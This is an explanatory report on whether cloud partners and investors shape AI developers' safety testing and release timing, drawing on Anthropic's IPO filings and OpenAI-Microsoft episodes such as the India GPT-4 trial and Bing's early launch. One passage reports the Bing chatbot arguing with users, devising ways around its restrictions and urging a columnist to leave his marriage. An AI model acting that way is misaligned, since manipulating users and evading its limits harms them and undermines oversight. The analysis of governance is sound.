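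Anthropic's prospectus warned investors about conflicts of interest with the cloud companies. They can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which could affect how much computing power they allocate to it and how hard they sell its products, and they might favour their own models. Companies write risk sections partly to protect themselves from lawsuits and list almost anything that could go wrong, so these warnings are not evidence that a partner has done any of this. They do show that Anthropic's lawyers and managers had thought about the possibility, which is enough for it to work as an unspoken threat.

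### Computing bills and the cost of leaving

Anthropic has committed to spending large minimum amounts with its three cloud partners, and these minimums rose between drafts of its IPO filing. Google's rose from $111.1 billion in September to $114.5 billion on 26 October and $121.3 billion on 2 November. Microsoft's rose from $31.4 billion in the September draft to $44.9 billion in the October draft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds up the November figures. The table compares them with the partners' investments and with an estimate from *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) of how much each year's spending matters to the partner.

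| Partner | Minimum that Anthropic must spend (2 November 2026) | Until | One year's spending as a share of the partner's revenue | Partner's investment in Anthropic (26 October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | 2033 | 4.1% | About $23 billion, with up to $20 billion more promised |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | 2036 | 1.5% | About $18 billion, with up to $15 billion more promised |
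| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | 2033 | 2.1% | Up to $5 billion, agreed in November 2025 |

Accounts of Amazon's investment in Anthropic differ. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* put it at $13 billion, with an option to invest another $20 billion, while another account put it at $8 billion, with up to $25 billion to follow. Both total $33 billion, so Mint probably counted as paid a $5 billion payment that the other account counted as promised.

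These minimums make it harder for Anthropic to leave a provider, because it must pay even for capacity it doesn't use. If it moved work from Amazon to Google and had used only $90 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would still owe Amazon the other $20 billion.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that by 10 November Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, almost all for computing. The three minimums make up less than a third of that total. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of it in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the $68 billion it would take in over a year if revenue stayed at its level in the third quarter of 2026, just under $17 billion.

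Anthropic can afford to do this for a while. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on 30 June 2026 the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding. When its share offering closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received another $91.6 billion, including about $12 billion for extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Seven business partners, including Google and Microsoft, bought a further $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price. Together these sums come to about $249 billion, or three and a half times the $70.7 billion, before fees and anything the company earned or spent after June.

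If Anthropic delayed a model from March to May, it would lose the extra revenue the model would have earned in between. Its bills for those two months, about $12 billion at next year's rate, would be due either way. These fixed bills determine how long the company could forgo the extra revenue, and with $249 billion it could do so for much longer than two months. A start-up with the same commitments but only six months of cash would be in a much weaker position.

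Anthropic can shift individual jobs between its suppliers' chips fairly easily, but replacing a whole supplier would be harder. It has adapted its software to run Claude on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Its prospectus, quoted in Rijo (2026), *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, describes these as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that one unit can stand in for another. Anthropic also warned investors that moving its work to other providers would be "costly, time-consuming" and could make its computing less efficient. If it lost a supplier, the remaining chips would already be busy with other work.

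The price of short-term computing gives a rough measure of how much a start-up depends on a partner's capacity. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It gave $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments as one of the two main reasons, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. It said such computing currently costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. A start-up that lost a partner and had to replace its computing quickly would face those prices, if it could find the capacity at all. Anthropic has told investors that the chipmaker TSMC has at times been unable to meet demand, according to Hindustan Times. Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO: 9 things investors must examine*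 reported that Anthropic also competes for computing power with much richer companies that own their data centres.

### Investment that arrives in stages

An investor that pays in instalments keeps some influence while it still has payments to make. Rijo's (2026) review of the contracts Anthropic filed with its prospectus, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Amazon's remaining $15 billion depends on capacity milestones and that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. By October, $20 billion of Google's financing remained.

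A revenue target affects release decisions much more directly than a capacity milestone does. Suppose a start-up must reach a certain level of sales by 31 December to unlock the next payment, and it plans to launch a new model in November. If its testers find a problem and the launch slips to January, the start-up may miss the target. Extra testing therefore puts the payment at risk, even though the investor hasn't asked for a hasty launch and may know nothing about the tests.

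It is unclear whether Google's targets work like this, because Anthropic blacked out the amounts in the published contract, along with the capacity figures behind Amazon's milestones. If the targets are far below what the company already earns, a two-month delay would make no difference. The $20 billion payment is also only about 8% of the money Anthropic can draw on after the share offering, so the company could carry on without it. Staged investment gives a partner the most leverage when a start-up is young and short of cash, neither of which was true of Anthropic in November 2026.

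Amazon supplies a large part of the computing capacity that Anthropic needs. If the capacity milestones for investment count Amazon's own deliveries, late chips could also delay investment. Nothing in the published terms indicates that Amazon plans such delays.

Broadcom, a chip company that finances some of Anthropic's equipment leases, charges 9% interest on notes issued in normal conditions and 13% on notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic can calculate that extra cost, but not what it would lose by displeasing a partner, so unspoken pressure works well where a contract leaves the partner some discretion.

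### What the partners would lose

The calculations so far include only Anthropic's losses. A partner that cut Anthropic off would also have losses, and Anthropic's managers know this, so they should consider a cutoff less likely than the size of Anthropic's bills suggests.

A partner can't withhold computing capacity it has promised without losing revenue, because Anthropic pays as the suppliers deliver. Anthropic can also cancel its contract with Amazon if Amazon commits a material breach. Refusing to supply agreed capacity would probably count as one, so Amazon could lose the rest of its $110 billion if it did this to punish a late launch. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carried Reuters' account of the September draft, neither side can cancel the Broadcom leases unless the other defaults.

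The official total excludes capacity that nobody has fully committed to yet. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* noted that the 2 November amendment put possible payments under arrangements without fixed dollar amounts at another $150 billion to $175 billion. A week earlier, the estimate for extra capacity on Google's chips, from Google and other providers, was $125 billion to $150 billion, with delivery between 2028 and 2031. These may be two versions of the same item. Either way, a start-up that wants early access to capacity in 2028 has a reason to stay on good terms with its providers in 2026.

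The cloud contracts matter less to the partners than to Anthropic. Its yearly spending with Amazon equals 1.5% of Amazon's revenue, and its larger contract with Google equals 4.1% of Alphabet's. Forecasts of future business make the partners look somewhat more dependent. Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for about half of the $2 trillion in orders that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle had on their books in the spring of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*. The article's headline figure of $200 billion came from The Information and is well above the minimum Anthropic later disclosed, so such estimates may include spending that Anthropic is not obliged to make.

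Amazon has more to lose from its stake in Anthropic than from its cloud contract with the company. On 30 September 2026 it valued its Anthropic shares and convertible notes at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it over ten years. If a quarrel or a botched launch took 10% off Anthropic's value, Amazon would lose almost $24 billion on paper, which is more than two years of Anthropic's minimum cloud payments. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* calculated that converting all the notes would have raised Amazon's stake to 23.8%, but Amazon chose not to waive a cap on its holding. Amazon has also built a data-centre campus, Rainier, solely for Anthropic's models. It could presumably rent the machines to someone else, but not immediately.

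Suppliers that have spent money on data centres need customers for them. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) pointed out that suppliers have to build or buy the capacity first, and that their profits depend on what it costs them. But computing power was scarce in 2026, and as long as that lasts, a supplier that loses a start-up can find another customer more easily than the start-up can find another supplier.

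Having several suppliers also helps Anthropic because no single supplier can stop its work. But the suppliers are not fully independent of one another. Broadcom helps design Google's chips, and a shortage at the chipmaker TSMC would affect almost all of them at once. Anthropic is increasingly leasing chips and building its own data centres, which should reduce its dependence on cloud providers but replaces one set of long-term bills with another.

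### From the figures to a safety decision

Amazon and Google, and to a lesser extent Microsoft, can therefore put pressure on Anthropic, but the accounts can't show which way they would push at any given time. Amazon collects its sales fees sooner if a model launches early, but with $238.7 billion at stake, it also has good reason to fear a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

These figures also cannot show whether dependence has already changed anything. If Anthropic spent fewer days testing each model as the clouds' share of revenue rose from 11% to 48%, that would look suspicious, but there could be other causes. Over the same three years, the models became far more capable, the tests changed, rivals released new products every few months and Anthropic hired thousands of people, any of which could have shortened or lengthened the testing. Comparing two launches a few months apart,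 with a large payment depending on only one of them, would be more informative, but such a pair cannot be identified because the targets are redacted.

If Anthropic expected to lose chips or sales, that would affect its judgement about when a model is ready. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, the company acknowledged in its prospectus that balancing safety against commercial goals is difficult. However, many commercial goals are unrelated to Amazon or Google.

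In September 2026, when Anthropic had already committed hundreds of billions of dollars, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves its models' capabilities. Dependence evidently didn't stop him from advocating a slowdown in public. Carrying one out is harder, and Zvi concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone, because it thinks a slowdown would work only if the whole industry joined in. That reason concerns Anthropic's rivals rather than its suppliers. The spending commitments may reinforce it, since a company that has promised to spend $900.9 billion needs fast growth. But Anthropic signed the contracts voluntarily, because it planned to grow quickly and needed the computers, so its suppliers can't be blamed for all of its hurry.

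US companies' filings must describe their dealings with major shareholders and other insiders, but Cape Fear Advisors noticed that Anthropic's prospectus defines these groups by voting shares. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so their relationships with Anthropic, which are among the largest in the document, fall outside the sections where an investor would normally look for conflicts of interest.

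### SpaceX's ninety days

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computers from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also owns the AI developer xAI. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that by October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, and that its monthly bills would be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December.

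Musk said that under the deal, SpaceX could reclaim the computing capacity if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Taken at face value, his statement means that a supplier could cut off an AI company's computing power for a safety reason. None of the cloud partners' published terms give them that power.

The documented right is broader, because it doesn't depend on harm or any other condition in the passage of SpaceX's share prospectus that Willison (2026) quotes. The passage states that either party may terminate the agreements "upon 90 days' notice". Under that term SpaceX could leave because Claude had helped to cause a disaster, because another customer had offered more money, or for any other reason. In June Musk wrote that SpaceX had requested the short commitment "as I thought we might need the compute back at some point", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is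 Short-Term*.

The remark about harm therefore adds little to the published legal position. It would matter legally if the full contract let SpaceX act sooner than 90 days after some harmful event, but no published term does. The remark is a hint about when Musk might use a right SpaceX already has. In the formula for Tern's expected cost, it changes p but leaves N at three months.

If SpaceX gave three months' notice on 1 March, Anthropic would keep the machines until 30 May. It could still launch a model due out in April and would have the spring to look for replacements. But it would need a very large amount of capacity, at $3.1 billion a month, in a tight market. From June, it might have to ration Claude among its customers, postpone training its next model or take chips away from research, including safety research.

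A condition about harm could make Anthropic more careful. If its managers believe that a serious incident would make them lose access to SpaceX's computers as well as damage their reputation, they have another reason to test a model for longer or release it only to vetted customers. An outside company that can withdraw computing power after a disaster might even do part of a regulator's job.

A regulator, though, would have to define harm, publish its evidence and let the company appeal. Musk has done none of this, and "harmed humanity" could mean anything from a biological attack to a chatbot whose political answers he dislikes. He also has a competing interest, because xAI builds Grok, a rival to Claude. SpaceX could give notice the week Anthropic released a model better than Grok and call the decision a safety measure, and outsiders would struggle to disprove that. Anthropic might respond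 to that risk by avoiding whatever it thinks would annoy Musk, which may not reduce danger.

Acting on the remark would be expensive for SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that Anthropic's yearly payments equal 63% of SpaceX's revenue, which makes SpaceX far more dependent than any of the three cloud companies. SpaceX could use the machines to train Grok or rent them to another developer, but it would have to replace the income. Anthropic can also leave on 90 days' notice, so either company can threaten to end the arrangement. Between May and October 2026, however, they signed for more capacity.

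## Following a model to release: who reviewed it and who set the date

Contracts and accounts show only what a partner could do to a start-up, so an investigator has to follow one model from the end of training to its release to find out what the partner did.

The investigator needs a list of everyone who had to approve the release and the date each of them did so. The investigator also needs a record of when the tests began and ended, what the testers found and what they hadn't finished by launch day. It also helps to know who wanted which release date, preferably from messages written at the time, because people tend to remember being more careful than they were. The investigator can then compare the plan with what happened, including any changes to the date, the safeguards, the list of customers or the version of the model released.

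One model can have several releases, and each needs its own record. Suppose Tern's board keeps to its release date of 1 May and Tern finishes every test, but Holloway uses its licence to put the same model into its office assistant on 1 March. The public would have a partly tested model for two months, yet someone reading only Tern's minutes would conclude that Tern had been careful and that nobody had influenced it.

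The fullest public record concerns OpenAI and Microsoft, because former employees have talked to reporters and executives have testified in a lawsuit. Leaks and testimony mostly concern releases that went wrong, so they are better evidence of how influence works than of how common it is.

### The Deployment Safety Board

In October 2023, ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said it had agreed with OpenAI on capability thresholds for frontier models. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was supposed to review any model that crossed a threshold before its first release or its use in a later product. The review processes dated from 2021.

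Teams from both companies documented how they had identified, measured and reduced risks, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and outside evaluations where they thought these appropriate. They also reviewed the model's abilities, because developers often discover these only after training. Microsoft then ran a second review on its own, testing the model inside a product, where it could add safeguards and measure whether they worked.

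Microsoft didn't explain who sat on the board, how it voted or whether one company could overrule the other. If Microsoft's members could stop OpenAI from putting a new model into ChatGPT, Microsoft had a consent right over a safety decision, which is more than FTC staff reported finding in any contract. If OpenAI's members could stop Microsoft from putting a model into its search engine, Bing, the board protected OpenAI from Microsoft. If the board only advised, both companies had a consultation right but no veto.

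Microsoft named GPT-4 among several models that had gone through the process, but gave no example of a model that the board had delayed, changed or refused. It also left out a test from the year before, in which people in India used an early version of GPT-4 that the board had not reviewed.

### The test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, told Roose (2024), a New York Times reporter, that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports of Bing acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling out the new version more widely.

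Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying the tests in India had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. His denial appears in the first version of the article, which the NZ Herald carried. In a second statement after publication, in June 2024, Shaw said that Microsoft had looked into the matter again and that Bing "did run a small flight" (a trial on a limited group of users) in which some of the results came from an early version of GPT-4. He added that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, although they received approval later.

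The second statement is strong evidence that some Bing users got results from an early version of GPT-4 before the approval, because companies seldom replace a denial with a less flattering account unless they have to.

The strange behaviour may not have come from GPT-4. Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, and in February 2023 it told Semafor that this feature used "earlier models". By late November 2022, according to Futurism's *Beta Busted*, testers were reporting problems on Microsoft's own question-and-answer forum. In an exchange reprinted by Fortune (2023), a user named Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, and the chatbot called this "a futile and desperate attempt". Outsiders can't tell which model wrote that reply, because the test mixed GPT-4's results with others.

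Microsoft evidently overlooked some of these complaints. A Microsoft manager wrote in February 2023 that the chatbot had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Semafor reported that he later acknowledged his team had missed some cases.

Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker article of April 2026 added an account of events inside OpenAI. In the passage Zvi quotes, Tasha McCauley, then a director, was leaving a board meeting when an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, recalled that the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

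On this account, OpenAI's management failed as well as Microsoft's, because the directors couldn't object to a skipped review they hadn't heard about. McCauley is not a neutral witness. She later voted to dismiss Altman, and Piedmont Exedra reported that she testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit to "real doubts" about whether the board could trust what he told it. But the article's central claim about Microsoft, that it had not completed a required review, matches what Shaw had conceded two years earlier.

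Whether OpenAI objected to the test is less certain. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), a summary of the New Yorker article, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test but Microsoft went ahead. The better accounts don't mention this, and the summary is a weak source for it because it misdates Microsoft's admission by almost two years, placing it after the New Yorker article. Madhyamam may have confused the test with Bing's later launch, which OpenAI reportedly did warn Microsoft about.

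Kokotajlo's claim that the board did nothing is also open to interpretation. His version and Shaw's can both be true, because a board that approves a test after the fact has not stopped it. The board's reasons for approving the test matter, but neither company has published them. The board may have approved it because Microsoft had fixed something or because the test had already happened.

Microsoft could run this trial without any special contractual right over OpenAI's releases because it had a copy of the model and a search engine with users. The joint review could work only if Microsoft brought the model to the board, and neither company has described any penalty for failing to do so.

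### Bing's chatbot, five weeks ahead of GPT-4

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a preview of its new Bing chatbot to the public. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and Microsoft confirmed that week that Bing had been using it for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft's users therefore had a version of OpenAI's most advanced model more than a month before OpenAI's own customers did. Businesses on Azure had to wait longer. When Microsoft announced GPT-4 for them, Bing and the company's new office assistant already ran on it.

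The chatbot soon began to argue with users, devise ways around its restrictions, and try to persuade a newspaper columnist to leave his marriage. OpenAI had warned Microsoft early in 2023 to slow down, because a version without enough training might give bizarre answers, according to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Microsoft launched anyway and declined to comment on the report.

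Microsoft's executives defended the early launch by arguing that lab testing could not find every problem. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, said of the columnist's conversation that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, who ran consumer marketing, said "You can't build the perfect product in a lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, criticises this approach as testing "in the wild". The executives had a point, since paid testers may not think to hold the long, odd conversations that ordinary people do. But Microsoft had already tried its chatbot on the public. Users in India had reported hostile replies months before the launch, and reading those complaints might have helped more than another month in the lab.

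The sequence fits the idea that a licence can let a partner release a start-up's technology on the partner's own timetable. Microsoft had the model, built its own product and chose to release it in February. OpenAI kept preparing its own version for March, and no one has reported that Bing's launch changed that date. Someone who looked only at whether Microsoft changed OpenAI's release decision would find no sign that it had, and would overlook Microsoft's earlier release, even though people downloaded the Bing app 750,000 times in its first week.

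Microsoft may also have released a less finished model. OpenAI completed GPT-4's training in August 2022 and then spent about six months fine-tuning it with human feedback. One contributor to *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, an online forum discussion, guessed that Microsoft had taken the August version and fine-tuned it separately. The evidence was circumstantial, chiefly Bing's tendency to repeat itself. If the guess is right, Bing's users got much of GPT-4's ability without most of OpenAI's work on its behaviour.

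OpenAI still chose what to train, even if Microsoft could deploy the same models, so the post that opened the discussion went too far in suggesting that OpenAI's own caution might mostly not matter. The author also noted later that Microsoft didn't seem to have immediate access to every new version. A start-up can do safety work before it hands a model over, but after the handover, delaying its own launch no longer keeps the model from the public.

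In the statement that contained his mistaken denial, Shaw also said that a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved Microsoft's first GPT-4-based release, in early 2023. His later correction did not withdraw this claim. The wording is odd, since Microsoft had dated the joint board's processes to 2021, but it suggests that Bing's launch went through some kind of review. If OpenAI took part, it both warned Microsoft and agreed to the launch, perhaps because different people gave the warning and the approval or because Microsoft made changes in between. Microsoft would then have acted partly with OpenAI's consent, and the licence would explain less than it first appears to.

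OpenAI had also surprised Microsoft by opening ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, sooner than Microsoft employees had expected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. Thurrott's *Report Details Internal Conflicts Over Microsoft’s AI Push* describes some people at Microsoft arguing that the company should hold off and learn from how customers used ChatGPT. Others worried that rivals could get the same technology, because Microsoft's access was not exclusive. If either launch hurried the other, ChatGPT's probably hurried Bing's, so the start-up would have influenced its partner's release.

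### Hurry that began inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff complained that they had too little time to test GPT-4o. The evidence suggests that OpenAI's own leaders set the short schedule, not Microsoft, which by the spring of 2024 had put billions of dollars into OpenAI and supplied its computers.

Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post (republished in the Sun Journal) that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date. Some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

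A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave a more favourable account. He said the evaluations took one week, which was enough to complete them, though the timing was "squeezed". The team had practised for several weeks so that it could start as soon as the model was ready. It had also warned the advisers who review the results that they would have little time. In April he and senior executives had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

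The fallback would have let OpenAI avoid releasing the riskier version, but it also shows how fixed the date was, since OpenAI planned to respond to bad results by changing the model rather than delaying the release. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners and had initially held back some multimedia features for further safety work, but it also committed to allowing more time in future. Fortune (2024) put the time for safety testing at nine days, though the two figures may cover different sets of tests.

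Neither the employees nor the company mentioned Microsoft when explaining the hurry. Microsoft sold OpenAI's models and used them in its own products, so it would have gained from almost any OpenAI launch. Its gain from an early launch therefore doesn't help to explain this date.

OpenAI's leaders could also get round a review without a partner's help. In a deposition heard in court in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*).

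At the same trial, Musk's lawyer asked an expert witness to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. This was an allegation, not a finding. Murati's testimony probably concerns the same model. Dupré describes the board as an internal one, but if it was the joint board, Altman kept a model away from a review in which Microsoft took part, much as Microsoft had kept one away from OpenAI in India.

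### Rivals as another explanation

Competition can lead to hurried tests, just as a demanding partner can. Fortune (2023) described GPT-4's release as "the latest salvo" in a contest between large technology companies. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* also put OpenAI's shorter testing in the context of a global race, and quoted Kokotajlo as saying of the leading developers that "they're all in a rush".

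If he is right, it would help to look at developers that have no partner. Google's own AI laboratory, for example, doesn't depend on an outside company for its computers. If its tests shortened at the same time as OpenAI's and by a similar amount, partners are unlikely to be the main cause. If only the start-ups with partners cut their tests, partners would be a more likely cause. No one has published testing times comparable enough to settle the question.

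Some simple arithmetic shows why a short test reveals so little by itself. Suppose an investigator knows that either Holloway or a rival's launch made Tern hurry, and at first thinks the two equally likely. Suppose also that pressure from a partner leads to a one-week test in 60% of cases and competition does so in 50%. After learning that Tern tested for one week, the investigator should put the chance that Holloway was responsible at

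0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

The estimate has hardly moved from one half. Then the investigator finds an email in which a Holloway executive links the April chips to a March launch. If such an email turns up in 30% of the cases where a partner was responsible, but in only 3% of the others, the chance becomes

(0.6 × 0.3) ÷ (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.03) ≈ 0.92.

The percentages are invented, and in reality both causes may operate at once. But the calculation shows why one email can be stronger evidence than a dozen complaints about short tests.

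A start-up can also face competitive pressure through its partner. Microsoft wanted a better Bing to compete with Google, so if it had pressed OpenAI to deliver a model sooner, the pressure would have come from both Microsoft and its competition with Google. An investigator could still ask whether OpenAI would have sped up without Microsoft's request.

Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 is a clearer case of competitive pressure. Its safety policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever other developers did. It removed that commitment, arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace.

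Amazon and Google had large stakes in Anthropic and sold its models, so they had an obvious interest in Anthropic not pausing. A company that had given in to its investors would also probably not announce it. Still, on the public evidence, rivals are the better explanation, because Anthropic gave that explanation in writing and the only evidence against Amazon and Google is that they had a motive.

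The change could matter to partners even if they had no part in it. A start-up with a binding public rule can tell an impatient partner that it has to delay a release. Without the rule, its managers have to defend each delay on its merits, perhaps to the company that supplies their chips. The change would make a release riskier only if Anthropic went ahead with a model that it would have held back under the old policy.

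### When a partner adds caution

Claims that a partner made a release safer need the same checks. Much of the evidence comes from Microsoft's 2023 account, which the company wrote for a government summit and had good reason to make reassuring.

Azure's content filters are the clearest safeguards. When a customer uses an OpenAI model through Azure, other AI models check the request and the answer and can block harmful material. Businesses can also use a Microsoft tool that scores text and images by how harmful they are. Microsoft turned on its safety system by default for Meta's Llama 2 model too, which suggests that these safeguards reflect a general policy for its cloud rather than a change at OpenAI.

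Microsoft listed five measures for Bing: a gradual release, filters, links to sources, hidden instructions to the model, and a limit on the number of exchanges in a conversation, which was meant to stop long conversations from drifting. These measures are directly relevant to the kind of failure that users saw in February 2023. The list has no dates, so it is unclear which measures were in place at launch and which Microsoft added in response to the failures.

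Joint testing is more likely to have changed OpenAI's own model. Microsoft reported that before Bing's preview it had worked with OpenAI on "extensive red teaming", in which experts attack a model to find its faults. If Microsoft's experts found a fault that OpenAI corrected before releasing GPT-4 in March, then Microsoft helped make the released model safer. OpenAI could also have learned from Bing's five weeks in public. Both are plausible, but Microsoft gave no example of a correction that OpenAI made as a result.

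The joint board is just as hard to assess. Requiring a second company to review a model before release adds a check that a start-up working alone would not have. Kokotajlo, who saw the process from OpenAI's side, said such protocols "rarely seemed to slow anything down", but the board could still have improved models without delaying them. Showing that it made a difference would require a record of a model before and after a review.

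At a New York City Council hearing in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI's representative, Morgan Dwyer, said the company had delayed launches to strengthen safeguards and would do so again if necessary (ABC Color, *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad*, 2026). She presented these as OpenAI's own decisions, without crediting a partner. The council's speaker had asked the companies to promise under oath not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders they hadn't chosen. Dwyer replied that OpenAI would not launch models it did not consider safe, which leaves that judgement to OpenAI.

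### Early and restricted access in 2026

By 2026, outside companies could be involved with a start-up's new model for security as well as commercial reasons. In April, Zvi reported that Anthropic had partnered with leading cybersecurity companies to fix thousands of previously unknown software flaws that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found. Anthropic had a good safety reason to bring in defenders quickly, because an attacker with a similar model could exploit the same flaws.

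An arrangement like this can still favour commercial partners. A start-up that lets a cloud company see a dangerous model early may have a good reason, because the company protects millions of customers' computers, or it may be favouring an investor. An investigator could compare the cloud company with companies that run equally important systems but have no financial tie to the start-up. If those companies had to wait, the start-up would need to explain why.

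Microsoft also still had a commercial route to influence. *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September Microsoft began selling GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, through Foundry, its service for businesses that build on AI models. By then OpenAI's products were supposed to ship first on Azure, but a launch there doesn't show that this term affected the release date. To show that, we would need to know when OpenAI's testers finished and whether the model then waited for Microsoft.

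Politicians were pressing for delay at the same time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported in October that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's "model pause" in place until independent oversight existed. Anyone reconstructing a release from this period has to consider whether governments and lawmakers, as well as partners and rivals, moved the date.

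In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would assess its safety work from inside the company. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the researcher Sydney Von Arx said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

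These limits matter for detecting a partner's influence, because the evidence may well be a chat message or a remark in a corridor. McCauley heard about India when an employee took her aside. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations, explained that its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and isn't on an approved list. An employee with a similar story about a partner might therefore decide not to tell it.

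### The cases compared

In this table, "no sign" means that the public record contains no evidence that something happened, which is weaker than evidence that it didn't happen.

| Case | Did the partner have a right or a source of pressure? | Did it use it? | Did the start-up's decision change? | Was the release safer or riskier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Yes. Microsoft had the model and its own search engine. | Yes, without the board's prior review. | No sign. Microsoft made this release itself. | Riskier for the users in the trial, though Microsoft called it small. |
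| Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Yes, through its licence and its own product. | Yes, reportedly against OpenAI's warning. | No sign. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. | Probably riskier than waiting, though Microsoft added some limits. |
| Model that Murati said Altman wanted to skip a safety board | Possibly, if it was the joint board. | No sign. | Altman reportedly tried to avoid the review himself. | Unknown without the missing review. |
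| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Yes, through investment and computing power. | No sign. | OpenAI's own leaders set the date that squeezed the tests. | Less time to find faults, though OpenAI called the tests sufficient. |
| Anthropic's pause commitments, February 2026 | Yes, through investment, computing power and sales. | No sign. | Yes, but Anthropic gave competition as the reason. | Depends on whether it releases a model it would once have held back. |
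| Azure content filters | Yes, over Microsoft's own service. | Yes. | No sign. | Probably safer for Azure's customers. |
| Joint reviews and red-teaming | Yes, through the board and shared testing. | Yes. | Unknown. Microsoft gave no example. | Possibly safer. |
| Claude Mythos and the security companies, April 2026 | Unclear. Some may also have had commercial ties. | No sign. | No sign that a partner changed the plan. | Safer if defenders repair flaws before attackers find them. |
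| GPT-6 Astra on Foundry, September 2026 | Yes. OpenAI's products ship first on Azure. | Unknown. | Unknown without the testing dates. | Unknown. |

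## When a board and a partner disagree: OpenAI in November 2023

A partner with a say in who runs a start-up can affect its tests and launch dates without ever commenting on them. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without consulting Microsoft. Within five days Altman had his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

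OpenAI's directors ran the nonprofit that controlled its commercial business. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to that business but had no board seat and no vote. Formally, the directors could act against Microsoft's wishes whenever they thought OpenAI's mission required it.

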